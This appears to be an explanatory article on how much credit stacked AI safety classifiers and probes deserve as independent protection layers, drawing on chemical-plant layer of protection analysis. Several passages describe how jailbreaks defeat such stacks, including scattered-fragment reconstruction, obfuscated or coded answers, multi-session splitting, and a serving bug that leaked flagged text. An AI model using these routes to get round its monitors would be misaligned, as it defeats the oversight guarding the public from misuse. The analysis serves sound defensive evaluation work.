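# When Stacked AI Safety Classifiers Count as Independent Layers of Protection

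## What are stacked safety classifiers, and what does it mean to credit one?

A safety classifier is a program that reads text going into or out of an AI model and estimates how likely that text is to be harmful. It is now usually a language model itself, often smaller than the one it guards and trained further for this task. Developers use these classifiers mainly against misuse, such as someone seeking a chat model's help with a chemical weapon. Much misuse involves jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes as ways of prompting meant to get around a model's safeguards and extract harmful information.

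Every classifier misses some harmful requests, so developers place several around one model, which is itself trained to refuse such requests. Together these safeguards form a stack. A second classifier may catch what the first one misses, but how much it adds depends on whether both miss the same requests. Most of the difficulty in judging a stack comes from determining how much their misses overlap.

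### One request through the stack

Suppose a user asks a model with three classifiers how to produce a restricted chemical, and wraps the request in a jailbreak. The input classifier scores the request first and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold that the developer has set. If the score stays below the threshold, the model could still refuse. If it answers, the output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which this classifier gives a new score at every token (a word or part of a word), so it can cut an answer off partway through. If the output classifier doesn't block the answer, the conversation-level classifier scores the request and answer together, over one exchange or many turns. It can catch an answer that looks harmless without the request. If its score also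 stays below the threshold, the instructions reach the user.

Actual stacks differ in their parts. Sharma and colleagues used an input and an output classifier; Cunningham and colleagues, at the same company a year later, replaced the input classifier with one that evaluates the answer together with the request. The example describes a veto arrangement, in which any one classifier can block and harm passes only if all of them miss. Multiplying miss rates makes sense only for stacks of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues also built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. An exchange is blocked only if both stages flag it, so a miss by either lets harm through. Two stages that each missed 10% of attempts independently would together miss 19%. Developers accept this because a cascade saves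 computation and lets the first stage flag many exchanges without refusing them.

A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts, from a stated set, that it lets through. The rate depends on the set. When Sharma and colleagues tested their later system on jailbreak attempts held out from training, the model alone refused 14% of them and the model with its classifiers refused more than 95%, but a harder or different set of attempts would have given other figures. The joint miss rate is the share of attempts that every classifier in the stack lets through. The conditional miss rate of a later classifier is the share it misses among the attempts that the earlier ones have already missed. For two classifiers, the joint miss rate is the first one's miss rate multiplied by the second one's conditional miss rate, whatever the classifiers have in common. Using the second classifier's ordinary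 miss rate in place of its conditional miss rate requires justification.

Stacked classifiers can also cause false refusals, in which a safeguard stops a harmless request from being answered. Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that a single classifier is enough to cause this error, so false refusals accumulate as classifiers are added, while misses decrease. Two classifiers that each stop 1% of harmless requests will together stop between 1% and 2%, however their errors overlap. The combined false refusal rate is therefore known to within a factor of two, while the benefit of the second classifier may be very large or zero. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals on ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues got the rate down to 0.05%.

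### Credit

To credit a safeguard is to let it lower an estimate of risk by a definite factor. According to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), AI developers have run large exercises in which people attack their safeguards, but the field lacks a systematic way to turn the results into risk estimates that could support a decision. The chemical industry has had such a method since the 1990s, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) says companies developed it as a simplified method that uses conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates.

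An analyst begins with one accident scenario and estimates how often the event that would set it off occurs. She then lists the layers that could stop the accident, estimates each one's probability of failing when needed, and multiplies the event's frequency by those probabilities. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, a set of slides from the consultancy Kenexis, gives an example. A control system fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator who should respond to the alarm fails one time in ten, and so does a check valve. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001 a year. If the company tolerates only 0.0001 a year, the plant needs another layer that reduces the frequency by a factor of ten. Because the estimates are coarse, credit comes in factors of ten. In the same slides, an operator or a check valve earns one credit, a relief valve in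 clean service earns two (a factor of 100), and a safeguard that cannot deliver at least a factor of ten does not qualify.

The multiplication is valid because only independent protection layers may be included in it. AIChE defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario independently of the initiating event and of any other layer.

In a classifier stack, the initiating event is a harmful attempt and the probability of failure on demand is the miss rate. If there are 10,000 attempts a year of the kind in the test set, a classifier with a 10% miss rate lets 1,000 through and earns one credit. A second classifier with the same miss rate also earns one credit and reduces the number to 100. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, run this sort of calculation with invented detection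 rates. When a user types an instruction intended to override the developer's, the model resists 60% of the time, the input filter stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%, so multiplying the miss rates gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. When the hostile instruction is in a document that the model retrieves, the model alone lets 80% through, and adding the input filter, which does not see retrieved documents, lowers that only to 76%. The same filter therefore deserves substantial credit against one kind of attack and almost none against another, even before considering whether the layers fail independently.

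### Two classifiers that each miss one attempt in ten

Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 harmful attempts and each misses 100. If the misses are independent, the second classifier misses 10% of the attempts that the first missed, just as it does of any others. That is 10 attempts, so the joint miss rate is 1%. If the misses are identical, the second classifier misses all 100, and the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as for the first classifier alone. In both cases, separate test reports would show a 10% miss rate for each classifier.

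Adding a third classifier with a 10% miss rate widens the gap. The combined miss rate is now 0.1% if the misses are independent but still 10% if they are identical, so the assumption about dependence can change the estimate a hundredfold. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same arithmetic to AI safety methods in general. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

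*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) states formally that, without any assumption about dependence, the only guarantee is that the joint miss rate is no higher than the smallest individual miss rate. A veto stack is therefore never worse than its best member at stopping harm. The product of the individual miss rates is a valid upper limit only once somebody has established independence, which Eslamimehr calls "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". A stack can in principle do better than the product, since two classifiers whose misses never coincided would have a joint miss rate of zero, but it would be rash to count on that without data.

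Partial dependence is more likely, and even a little of it can greatly increase the joint miss rate. Darapaneni and colleagues mention Telugu written in Latin letters, which an input classifier may fail to parse and an output classifier will then fail to parse as well. Suppose every classifier misses 2% of the attempts in the running example for this reason, and misses on the other 98% are independent, at a rate of about 8.2%, which keeps each classifier's overall miss rate at 10%. Two classifiers then have a joint miss rate of 2.7%, and a third lowers it to 2.1%. Adding more classifiers could not bring it below 2%; only reducing the share of attempts affected by the shared cause could. Eslamimehr proves more generally that if a shared cause may defeat all the detectors on some fraction of cases, adding detectors cannot certify a joint miss rate below that fraction.

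### From correlation to a joint miss rate

Most dependence has no single nameable cause, and a correlation coefficient is then the handier summary. Write down a 1 for each attempt that a classifier misses and a 0 for each that it catches. Two classifiers give two columns of ones and zeros over the same attempts, and the ordinary correlation between the columns is the error correlation, phi (φ). It is 0 when the misses have no association and 1 when they are identical. With p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates, the covariance of the columns is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and their standard deviations are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging the definition of a correlation gives

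joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

This identity holds for any two classifiers on the same set of inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) notes that the multiplication rule is the special case where φ is zero, and that the second term is the amount by which a stack falls short of that rule.

In the running example, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. For φ = 0.43, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487, or about 4.9%. Yang found a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of language models vetting AI agents' proposed actions, with no attacker adapting to the models.

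| Misses of the two classifiers | Joint miss rate | Second classifier's conditional miss rate | Attempts that pass, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (φ = 0) | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Correlated (φ = 0.43) | 4.9% | 49% | 487 |
| Identical (φ = 1) | 10% | 100% | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the second classifier halves the number of attempts that pass. Alotaibi and Ahmed are right that positive correlation does not make stacking pointless, because the second classifier helps whenever it blocks anything that the first admits. But halving is far less than the tenfold reduction expected from the second classifier's own test result, and it earns no credit in a scheme whose smallest unit is a factor of ten.

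More accurate classifiers would not necessarily close the gap either. When both classifiers have the same miss rate p, the identity simplifies to a conditional miss rate of p + φ(1 − p) for the second. If both miss rates fall from 10% to 1% while φ stays at 0.43, the conditional miss rate falls only from 49% to 44%. The stack lets far less through because the first classifier misses a tenth as much as before. But the second still catches only about 56% of what the first misses, whereas it would catch 99% if the two were independent.

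Phi is easy to misread because it can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one classifier misses 5% of attempts, another misses 20%, and the weaker one misses everything that the stronger one misses. The weaker classifier then adds nothing, yet φ is only 0.46. A value near 0.43 would mean a useful second layer in the running example but a nearly useless one here. The conditional miss rate doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer number to ask for.

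The identity also requires that both classifiers face the same inputs. Evaluating each on a different collection of jailbreaks yields p₁ and p₂ but not φ. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that a deployed stack may run its safeguards in sequence, and one that rewrites the prompt changes the next one's input. The joint miss rate measured by running the safeguards side by side is then no longer the miss rate of the assembled system.

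### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Discussions of stacks often use these three words as if they were interchangeable. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *redundancy* (2014) as the provision of alternative elements, "identical or diverse", any of which can perform the function whatever state the others are in. Running two copies of one input classifier is redundancy. It protects against a server crash but not against a cleverly worded request, because both copies give the request the same score.

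Diversity means using different methods to do the same job. The entry *diversity* (2014) describes it as a defence against common cause failure, in which one cause makes several layers fail. A classifier that reads requests and one that reads answers are diverse, as are two classifiers from different companies. A designer can choose diversity, and an auditor can confirm it from the design documents.

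Classifiers are independent if, on a given set of attempts, their joint miss rate equals the product of their separate miss rates. This is a statistical property of their failures, so it cannot be established from their designs alone. Classifiers from two companies may both fail on romanised Telugu, in which case they are diverse but dependent. Electropedia's entry *diverse redundancy* (2015) gives the purpose of different designs as reducing "the likelihood of common cause failures", not eliminating them. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly conclude from decades of research on combining classifiers that one has to measure whether the classifiers fail on different inputs, rather than infer it from their looking different.

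Measuring how often all the classifiers miss the same harmful attempt takes a lot of work when the classifiers are reasonably good. If three classifiers each missed 10% of harmful attempts independently, all three would miss an average of one attempt in a test set of 1,000.

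## What do input, output and conversation-level classifiers see, and what do they share?

Joint misses are so rare in tests that anyone judging a stack has to rely partly on its design, meaning what each classifier reads and what its developers used to build it. The design suggests where two classifiers are likely to fail together, though it cannot establish that they are independent. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have both described their stacks, and both changed them considerably between early 2025 and September 2026.

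### Anthropic's first pair

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a plain-language list of what users may and may not obtain. The chemical-weapons version that Sharma and colleagues published classes purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The team gave such a list to a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and used it to generate requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The team created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. It also added harmless material from contractors to reduce false refusals. It trained both the input classifier and the output classifier on data made this way.

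Unlike the input classifier, the output classifier never receives the request. It was trained to predict, from the part of the answer written so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful.

An answer contains information that can't be inferred from the request. OpenAI noted in its system card for GPT-5 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) that some requests are safe to answer in outline, but a detailed enough answer could help a malicious user. An input classifier has to decide before that detail exists. Jailbreaks also tend to disguise the request more than the answer. Sharma and colleagues were surprised to find that their output classifiers did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones. They suggest that the new disguises were unfamiliar only to the input classifier, and that these jailbreaks often degraded the model's answers, making them look more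 suspicious.

The request shows what the user wants and how the answer should be written. A user can tell the model to reply in a code, which makes the answer meaningless without the key. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block requests that set up coded communication, as well as requests for harmful content. This made the input classifier responsible for covering a weakness of the output classifier.

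The team replayed a random tenth of the prompts from its red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier's conditional miss rate was thus about 25%, meaning it missed about a quarter of the successful attacks that the input classifier had let through. The result comes from a prototype so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. To tell whether the 25% reflects dependence, one would also need the output classifier's miss rate on its own for the same prompts.

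An output classifier can also catch an answer too late. In a simulation with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, a later version of the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of those cases the user would already have seen harmful text. Counting these as misses raises the miss rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

### Harm that neither half shows

Suppose a user proposes a game in which "flour" stands for another substance, identified only by a riddle, and the model then explains how to weigh, mix and dry the "flour". Games with invented vocabulary and recipes are both common, so only a classifier that reads both the user's message and the model's response has a good chance of noticing that this recipe isn't about food.

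Making the separate classifiers stricter would be a poor remedy because they would refuse too many harmless exchanges. Suppose that 1% of harmless requests introduce a private vocabulary and 2% of harmless answers are recipes. An input classifier that blocked every such request would refuse 1% of harmless traffic, and an output classifier that blocked every recipe would refuse 2%. If the two features are unrelated, only 0.02% of harmless exchanges have both. Anthropic set the thresholds in its later tests so that a system refused about 0.1% of a public collection of chats. A classifier that reads both the request and the answer can block the combination within that limit, but blocking all such requests or all recipes would exceed it.

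Cunningham and colleagues found two families of attack that exploited this gap in the original pair. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking text, such as computer code, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it, so the input classifier sees the question only in fragments. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model swap revealing words for innocent ones or answer in metaphors, so the output classifier sees no obviously harmful text. An attacker can use both at once.

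Such an attack exposes a dependence that the designers created by making the input classifier the main safeguard against coded answers. Once a request had got a code past it, the output classifier had to judge text that it might be unable to interpret. On those attempts, the output classifier's conditional miss rate could approach 100%, however well it did on plain answers. This dependence would remain even if two unrelated companies had built the classifiers from separate data, because it comes from how the work is divided between them.

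These attacks usually make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions under normal conditions. It answered 49% correctly under one attack that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, and 32.3% under another. These drops don't reassure the team much, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces the model's capability less.

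### Reading the exchange as a whole

Anthropic's remedy was a conversation-level classifier, which it calls an exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the request together with the answer so far after each batch of tokens the model writes. Fragments that look harmless in the request often become recognisable when the model starts joining them up, and a substituted word is easier to spot beside the text that introduced it. This required no special training, because Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well when given both the request and the answer.

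Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the original pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four attacks on the original pair answered all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

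The evidence is weaker than the halved rate suggests. If the two systems had been equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still have occurred about one time in four. The exchange classifier also applied a larger model to answers than the old output classifier did, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement may come from size rather than context. Still, the counts are not the only evidence that context helped, because that explanation also fits the attacks that prompted the change.

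### Does reading more make the other classifiers unnecessary?

An exchange classifier reads everything that the input and output classifiers read. Anthropic's input classifier is redundant alongside its exchange classifier, which is the same trained model and begins by scoring the same request. With the same threshold, the exchange classifier blocks every request that the input classifier would have blocked. If a developer ran both, the input classifier's conditional miss rate would be 100%.

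An output classifier, by contrast, might stop some answers that an exchange classifier passes, even though the exchange classifier reads more text. Having more text guarantees only that an ideal classifier could do at least as well. A real one may score an answer lower when the request is attached. A long request full of plausible professional background could make a dangerous answer look legitimate, but it has no direct effect on a classifier that never reads it. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the two could work side by side, but they tested the simpler arrangement with the exchange classifier alone, so their red-teaming doesn't show how often the output classifier would stop answers that the exchange classifier missed. To find out, a developer would have to count the harmful answers that the output classifier stops after the exchange classifier has passed them.

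A single exchange can also lack relevant information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the conversation as a whole can. For cybersecurity, it warns that a user can carry out a harmful operation by combining individually permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products. A classifier that reads single exchanges will miss harm spread over several turns for the same reason that an output classifier misses a coded answer. A classifier that reads whole conversations has the same problem when the harm is spread over several conversations.

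According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company widened the context that its monitoring systems use for high-risk users. But using wider context requires a way to link requests. OpenAI also runs a monitor that looks for AI agents exceeding their instructions, and some requests from customers' software reach it with no identifier to connect them. The monitor can check each of these requests, but it cannot combine them into one history.

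### Probes on the model's activations

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by screening all traffic with a classifier about a third as large and passing roughly 10% of it to the larger one. Together with other efficiency improvements, this cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe.

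A probe doesn't read text directly. As the guarded model processes a token, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations at the current token, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A running average over recent tokens keeps one odd value from triggering the probe. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one openly available model, the team estimates that the probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

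A probe that works during an answer is hard to train because it must score every token, while the label describes the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin just like a harmless one, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half throughout the shared beginning. The team instead gave most weight to tokens where the probe already indicated harm, which let the probe score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

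A probe reads the guarded model's activations, which reflect how the model has processed the text. If the model has worked out a disguised question in order to answer it, the plain meaning may be present in those activations even though it appears nowhere in the exchange. This advantage is only plausible, but the team did find that a probe complements a text classifier better than a second text classifier does. A text classifier processes the exchange from scratch, so it can extract information that the guarded model has not represented in a form that a weighted sum of its activations can detect.

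The production version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs a probe on all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a similar sequence in Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards, where a probe checks all traffic and a trained language model judges the flagged conversations.

### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

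OpenAI's two tiers differ mainly in what they check. A fast topical classifier determines whether a conversation concerns a sensitive field. If it does, a slower language model trained to reason about safety policy decides which category of threat, if any, the response belongs to, and blocks responses in the high-risk categories. Cunningham and colleagues cite the version OpenAI used for GPT-5 in 2025, whose topical classifier looked for biology.

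For Astra, OpenAI applies the two tiers to biology and chemistry and to cybersecurity. It also uses two types of topical classifier, one that reads activations and an updated version of the older type. A flag from any of them sends the conversation to the safety reasoner. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while the user is receiving it. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the answer either resumes or stops.

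Screening for subject has an advantage over screening for harm. A jailbreak can make a request look legitimate without hiding its subject, so the topical classifier may still flag it. But a jailbreak that hides the subject can defeat the whole monitor, because the topical classifier won't pass the conversation to the safety reasoner. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts and has no separate topic filter.

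The model's own refusals are a safeguard in addition to the monitor. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is an unusually explicit attempt at diversity, but the model and the monitor can still miss the same attempts despite separate training. OpenAI reports the monitor's end-to-end performance, but a test of decorrelation would need to compare which attempts the model and the monitor each miss when both are tested on the same set.

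| Pair | What only the first has | What only the second has |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | The user's wording and instructions for the answer | The detail of the answer |
| Input and exchange classifiers | Nothing | The answer, together with the request |
| Output and exchange classifiers | No extra text, but a score that the request cannot directly influence | The request that gives the answer its meaning |
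| Exchange classifier and a classifier that reads many turns | Nothing | The other turns |
| Probe and text classifier | The guarded model's activations | Its own processing of the text |
| Topical classifier and safety reasoner | Conversations that nobody escalates | No extra text, but finer categories of harm |

### Veto and cascade

The figures for two classifiers in a veto arrangement don't apply to a cascade. Let p₁ and p₂ be the classifiers' individual miss rates and J the rate at which both miss. A veto arrangement has a miss rate of J. In a cascade, an attempt gets through if either stage misses it, so the miss rate is p₁ + p₂ − J, which counts attempts that both miss only once. The two rates add up to p₁ + p₂, so any change in overlap that improves one arrangement worsens the other. For two classifiers that each miss 10%, the results are as follows.

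| Misses of the two classifiers | Veto misses | Cascade misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Correlated (φ = 0.43) | 4.9% | 15.1% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

A cascade that refuses an exchange only when both stages flag it misses at least as many harmful exchanges as its weaker stage would alone. The second stage would miss 10% if it ran on all the traffic, and putting another classifier in front of it can only increase that. Adding the second stage therefore doesn't catch more harmful exchanges, but it reduces false refusals because a harmless exchange now has to trigger both classifiers. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's production system escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and flagged 0.05% for refusal, so more than 99 in 100 escalated exchanges would have gone through.

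A second stage can still help indirectly, by allowing the developer to set a very low threshold for the first. Cunningham and colleagues set their first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. If the first stage misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 10%, the cascade misses 10% when the overlap is complete and 10.9% when the misses are independent. This is close to the result of running the better, second-stage classifier on everything, but takes a fraction of the compute. The cascade's overall miss rate already includes that benefit. Multiplying the stages' miss rates would give 0.1% and understate the misses at least a hundredfold.

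OpenAI's monitor uses both kinds of logic. Either type of topical classifier can escalate an attempt, so the first stage loses only those that both miss, but the safety reasoner must then agree before anything is blocked. Suppose the two topical classifiers and the reasoner each miss 10% of attempts. If all three are independent, the topical classifiers together miss 1% and the whole monitor misses 10.9%. If the topical classifiers miss the same attempts and the reasoner's misses are independent of theirs, the monitor misses 19%. The monitor therefore misses fewer attempts when the topical classifiers' misses differ from each other, but more when the reasoner's misses differ from theirs.

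In Anthropic's production system, the final score at the second stage is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75, and a threshold of zero would block the exchange even though the classifier alone would have passed it. A high probe score can therefore make up for a miss by the classifier. But if the probe fails to escalate an exchange, the classifier never receives it and can't correct the error.

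In a risk calculation, each of these cascades counts as one safeguard with one miss rate. It can then form a veto arrangement with a safeguard outside it, such as the model's own refusals. Anthropic's grouping of safeguards in a risk report is compatible with this, since it lists "real-time classifier guards" under a single heading, beside offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme.

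### Shared ingredients

Classifiers that read different text may still have most of their other ingredients in common. The developers disclose these ingredients unevenly.

| Ingredient | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | OpenAI, on Astra's misuse monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Disclosed: one constitution for both classifiers, with an example in full | Partly: a constitution on weapons, subject only | Partly: a taxonomy of threats, without its text |
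| Generator of training data | Disclosed: one process for both | Disclosed: the same process, also used for the probe | Not described |
| Labels | Disclosed: from the same process | Disclosed: the probe learned from another classifier's scores | Not described |
| Base model | Disclosed: the same for both | Partly: Claude models, some unnamed; the probe uses the guarded model | Partly: the reasoner resembles an OpenAI open model |
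| Red-team findings | Partly: generated attacks used in training | Partly: past attacks guided a threshold | Partly: one testing effort for the model and its safeguards |
| Threshold tuning | Disclosed: both tuned together | Disclosed: mostly on one public set of chats | Partly: activation classifiers tuned for each model |
| Serving system | Partly: one flaw reported | Partly: flaws mentioned in general | Partly: the pausing mechanism |
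| Staff | Disclosed | Disclosed | Not described |

The input and output classifiers are trained from the same policy text, so they share its omissions. The published chemical-weapons constitution restricts most of its topics to chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a dangerous chemical is missing from that schedule, training gives neither classifier a clear basis for flagging it. A better model or more training examples would not correct the omission.

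The generator can also leave out some kinds of examples, such as a style of request it rarely writes. Labels can pass errors from one classifier to another. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the data used for the text classifiers, and took its labels from the scores of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Where that classifier was wrong, the probe trained on a wrong label. They report similar performance with labels from the original process, but two probes can perform equally well and still miss different attempts.

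Anthropic fine-tuned the prototype's input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model they guarded, and the later pair from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because both classifiers in a pair share a base model, both may struggle with a language or notation that the base model handles badly. In the prototype, the guarded model might have had the same difficulty and given a poor answer. A smaller classifier guarding a larger model lacks that protection, because the larger model may understand a request that the classifier doesn't.

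Training on red-team findings improves each classifier, but it makes the stack strongest against known attacks. Anthropic used the same library of jailbreak transformations for training examples and automated tests. To test on unfamiliar attacks as well, Sharma and colleagues held back 5,681 attempts built from transformations absent from training. For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues used test attacks only from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. These precautions make a miss rate more believable, but they don't prevent the classifiers from having the same gaps in their training.

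Thresholds are a less obvious source of dependence. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false refusals within set limits. This is sensible because it lets each classifier compensate for the other. But it also fits the pair to one collection of jailbreaks, and both classifiers may miss the same attack more often when the attacks are new.

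Bugs in the serving system can let harmful output through even when every classifier judges correctly. During the red-teaming of the original pair, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. The cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. That error affected one classifier, but a fault in the code that sends traffic to the classifiers could disable all of them at once. Cunningham and colleagues also report that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the system from end to end.

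People who work on several classifiers in a stack can bring the same assumptions to each one. The 2025 paper names six people who led classifier training but doesn't list separate leads for the input and output classifiers. In 2026, one person led the work on probes and another led the work on exchange classifiers, but both were among those six.

Several models may also share the same safeguards. Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological misuse protections as Claude Opus 5, so a weakness in those protections could affect both. Activation classifiers are harder to reuse across models because activation patterns differ, so OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model.

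Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system, and OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report that includes information potentially useful to attackers. Outsiders can therefore confirm that Anthropic's original pair of classifiers shared a policy, data process and base model, but they cannot tell from OpenAI's system card how far its classifiers share these. Someone with access to the internal records could check each row of the table.

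## When does process safety let two layers count separately?

Almost any two safeguards share something, so if any sharing ruled out separate credit, neither a chemical plant nor a classifier stack could be credited with more than one layer. Process-safety engineers have therefore had to work out how much sharing they can tolerate. In layer of protection analysis, they use simple rules that give a safeguard either full separate credit or none. When those rules are too crude, they use more detailed calculations.

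### Four tests for a layer

Kenexis's training slides give four tests for an independent protection layer: specificity, independence, dependability and auditability. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), the AIChE branch that produced the first LOPA book in 2001, has a longer list that also includes access security (preventing people from tampering with the layer) and management of change (reviewing modifications before making them).

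Specificity means that the safeguard was designed to stop the accident under analysis. King (2015), in *LOPA*, describes a team that credited a high-temperature alarm with a tenfold reduction in the likelihood of an accident that could kill up to 16 people. The operator's instructions in the plant's alarm manual were to check two valves and a gas flow, and included no step that would stop the temperature rising. The manual also rated the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, and the operator would have had only a few minutes to act. King thinks it would have been more reasonable to assume a failure probability of 1, which gives the alarm no credit.

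Independence applies to people as well as equipment. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* explains that if an operator's mistake starts the accident, an analyst can't count a response that relies on the same operator as a layer of protection. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) applies the rule to whole teams, so an analyst may count a work group, such as one shift, only once in a scenario. Bridges and Dowell helped originate LOPA.

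Dependability requires at least a tenfold reduction, and this requirement covers everything the layer needs to work. A relief valve, for example, does nothing if somebody has closed the block valve next to it. Company studies found that relief valves had a failure probability of 0.1% to 2%, but that the probability of finding a block valve closed by mistake was about 1% to 4%, even where a tag marked it as sealed open. The committee for a later CCPS book therefore assigned a 10% failure probability to relief valves with such block valves until a site could demonstrate a lower one. By the same reasoning, the miss rate of Anthropic's output classifier should include the programming error that let flagged text reach users.

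Auditability means that the plant can test the layer and keep records of the results. Bridges and colleagues insist that a plant can't rely on a handbook value if its own tests show a worse one. But tests can miss faults. In a worked example from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), the factor by which a shutdown system reduces risk drops from about 700 to 295 once the calculation allows for annual tests that find only 85% to 98% of hidden faults, depending on the component.

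### One cause, one credit

If a common cause can defeat several layers, Primatech's rule is to credit only one of them. The rule applies even when the layers share little, because LOPA only multiplies failure probabilities and cannot represent partial dependence. An analyst who suspects a common cause must either ignore it, which is unsafe, or leave a layer out of the calculation.

Primatech suggests keeping the layer with the highest failure probability, to be conservative, or the one that has to act first. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and the other 1%. Keeping only the weaker one gives a joint failure probability of 10%, although both can't fail together more often than the better one fails, which is 1% of the time. The extra caution makes sense only if the analyst doubts the 1% estimate.

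An analyst who lists functions rather than equipment can miss a shared part. King found an analysis of a runaway chemical reaction that credited two automatic responses, one using cooling water and the other emergency water. The water supplies were independent, but both responses relied on the same temperature sensors, so King treats them as one layer. Suppose each response fails 10% of the time, including the 5% of the time when the sensors fail. Both responses would then fail about 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent.

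Bridges and colleagues have also seen companies split one safety function into two on paper to make its failure probability look lower. A system with two sensors, one logic solver (the computer that reads the sensors and issues commands) and two valves becomes two systems with one sensor and one valve each. The calculation then leaves out the shared logic solver and anything that could disable both sensors or both valves.

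### Two functions in one control system

Two functions are harder to judge when they have their own sensors and valves but run on the same computer. A plant's basic process control system keeps flows, temperatures and pressures in their normal ranges. It runs many control loops, each with a sensor and a final element such as a valve, and the loops usually share a logic solver.

Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis, illustrated the problem in a 2025 podcast with a fired heater, in which burners heat a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the burners down to a minimum when it detects low flow. It can also sound an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so that an operator intervenes. If a pump fails and stops the flow, do these two responses earn one credit or two?

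CCPS's 2001 book permits two approaches, and The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* summarises them. Approach A assumes that when one loop fails, every other loop on the same logic solver fails too. The control system therefore gets one credit however many loops it runs, and none if its own failure started the accident. The case for it is that the rule is clear, needs no reliability data and leaves no room for an analyst to overlook something the loops share.

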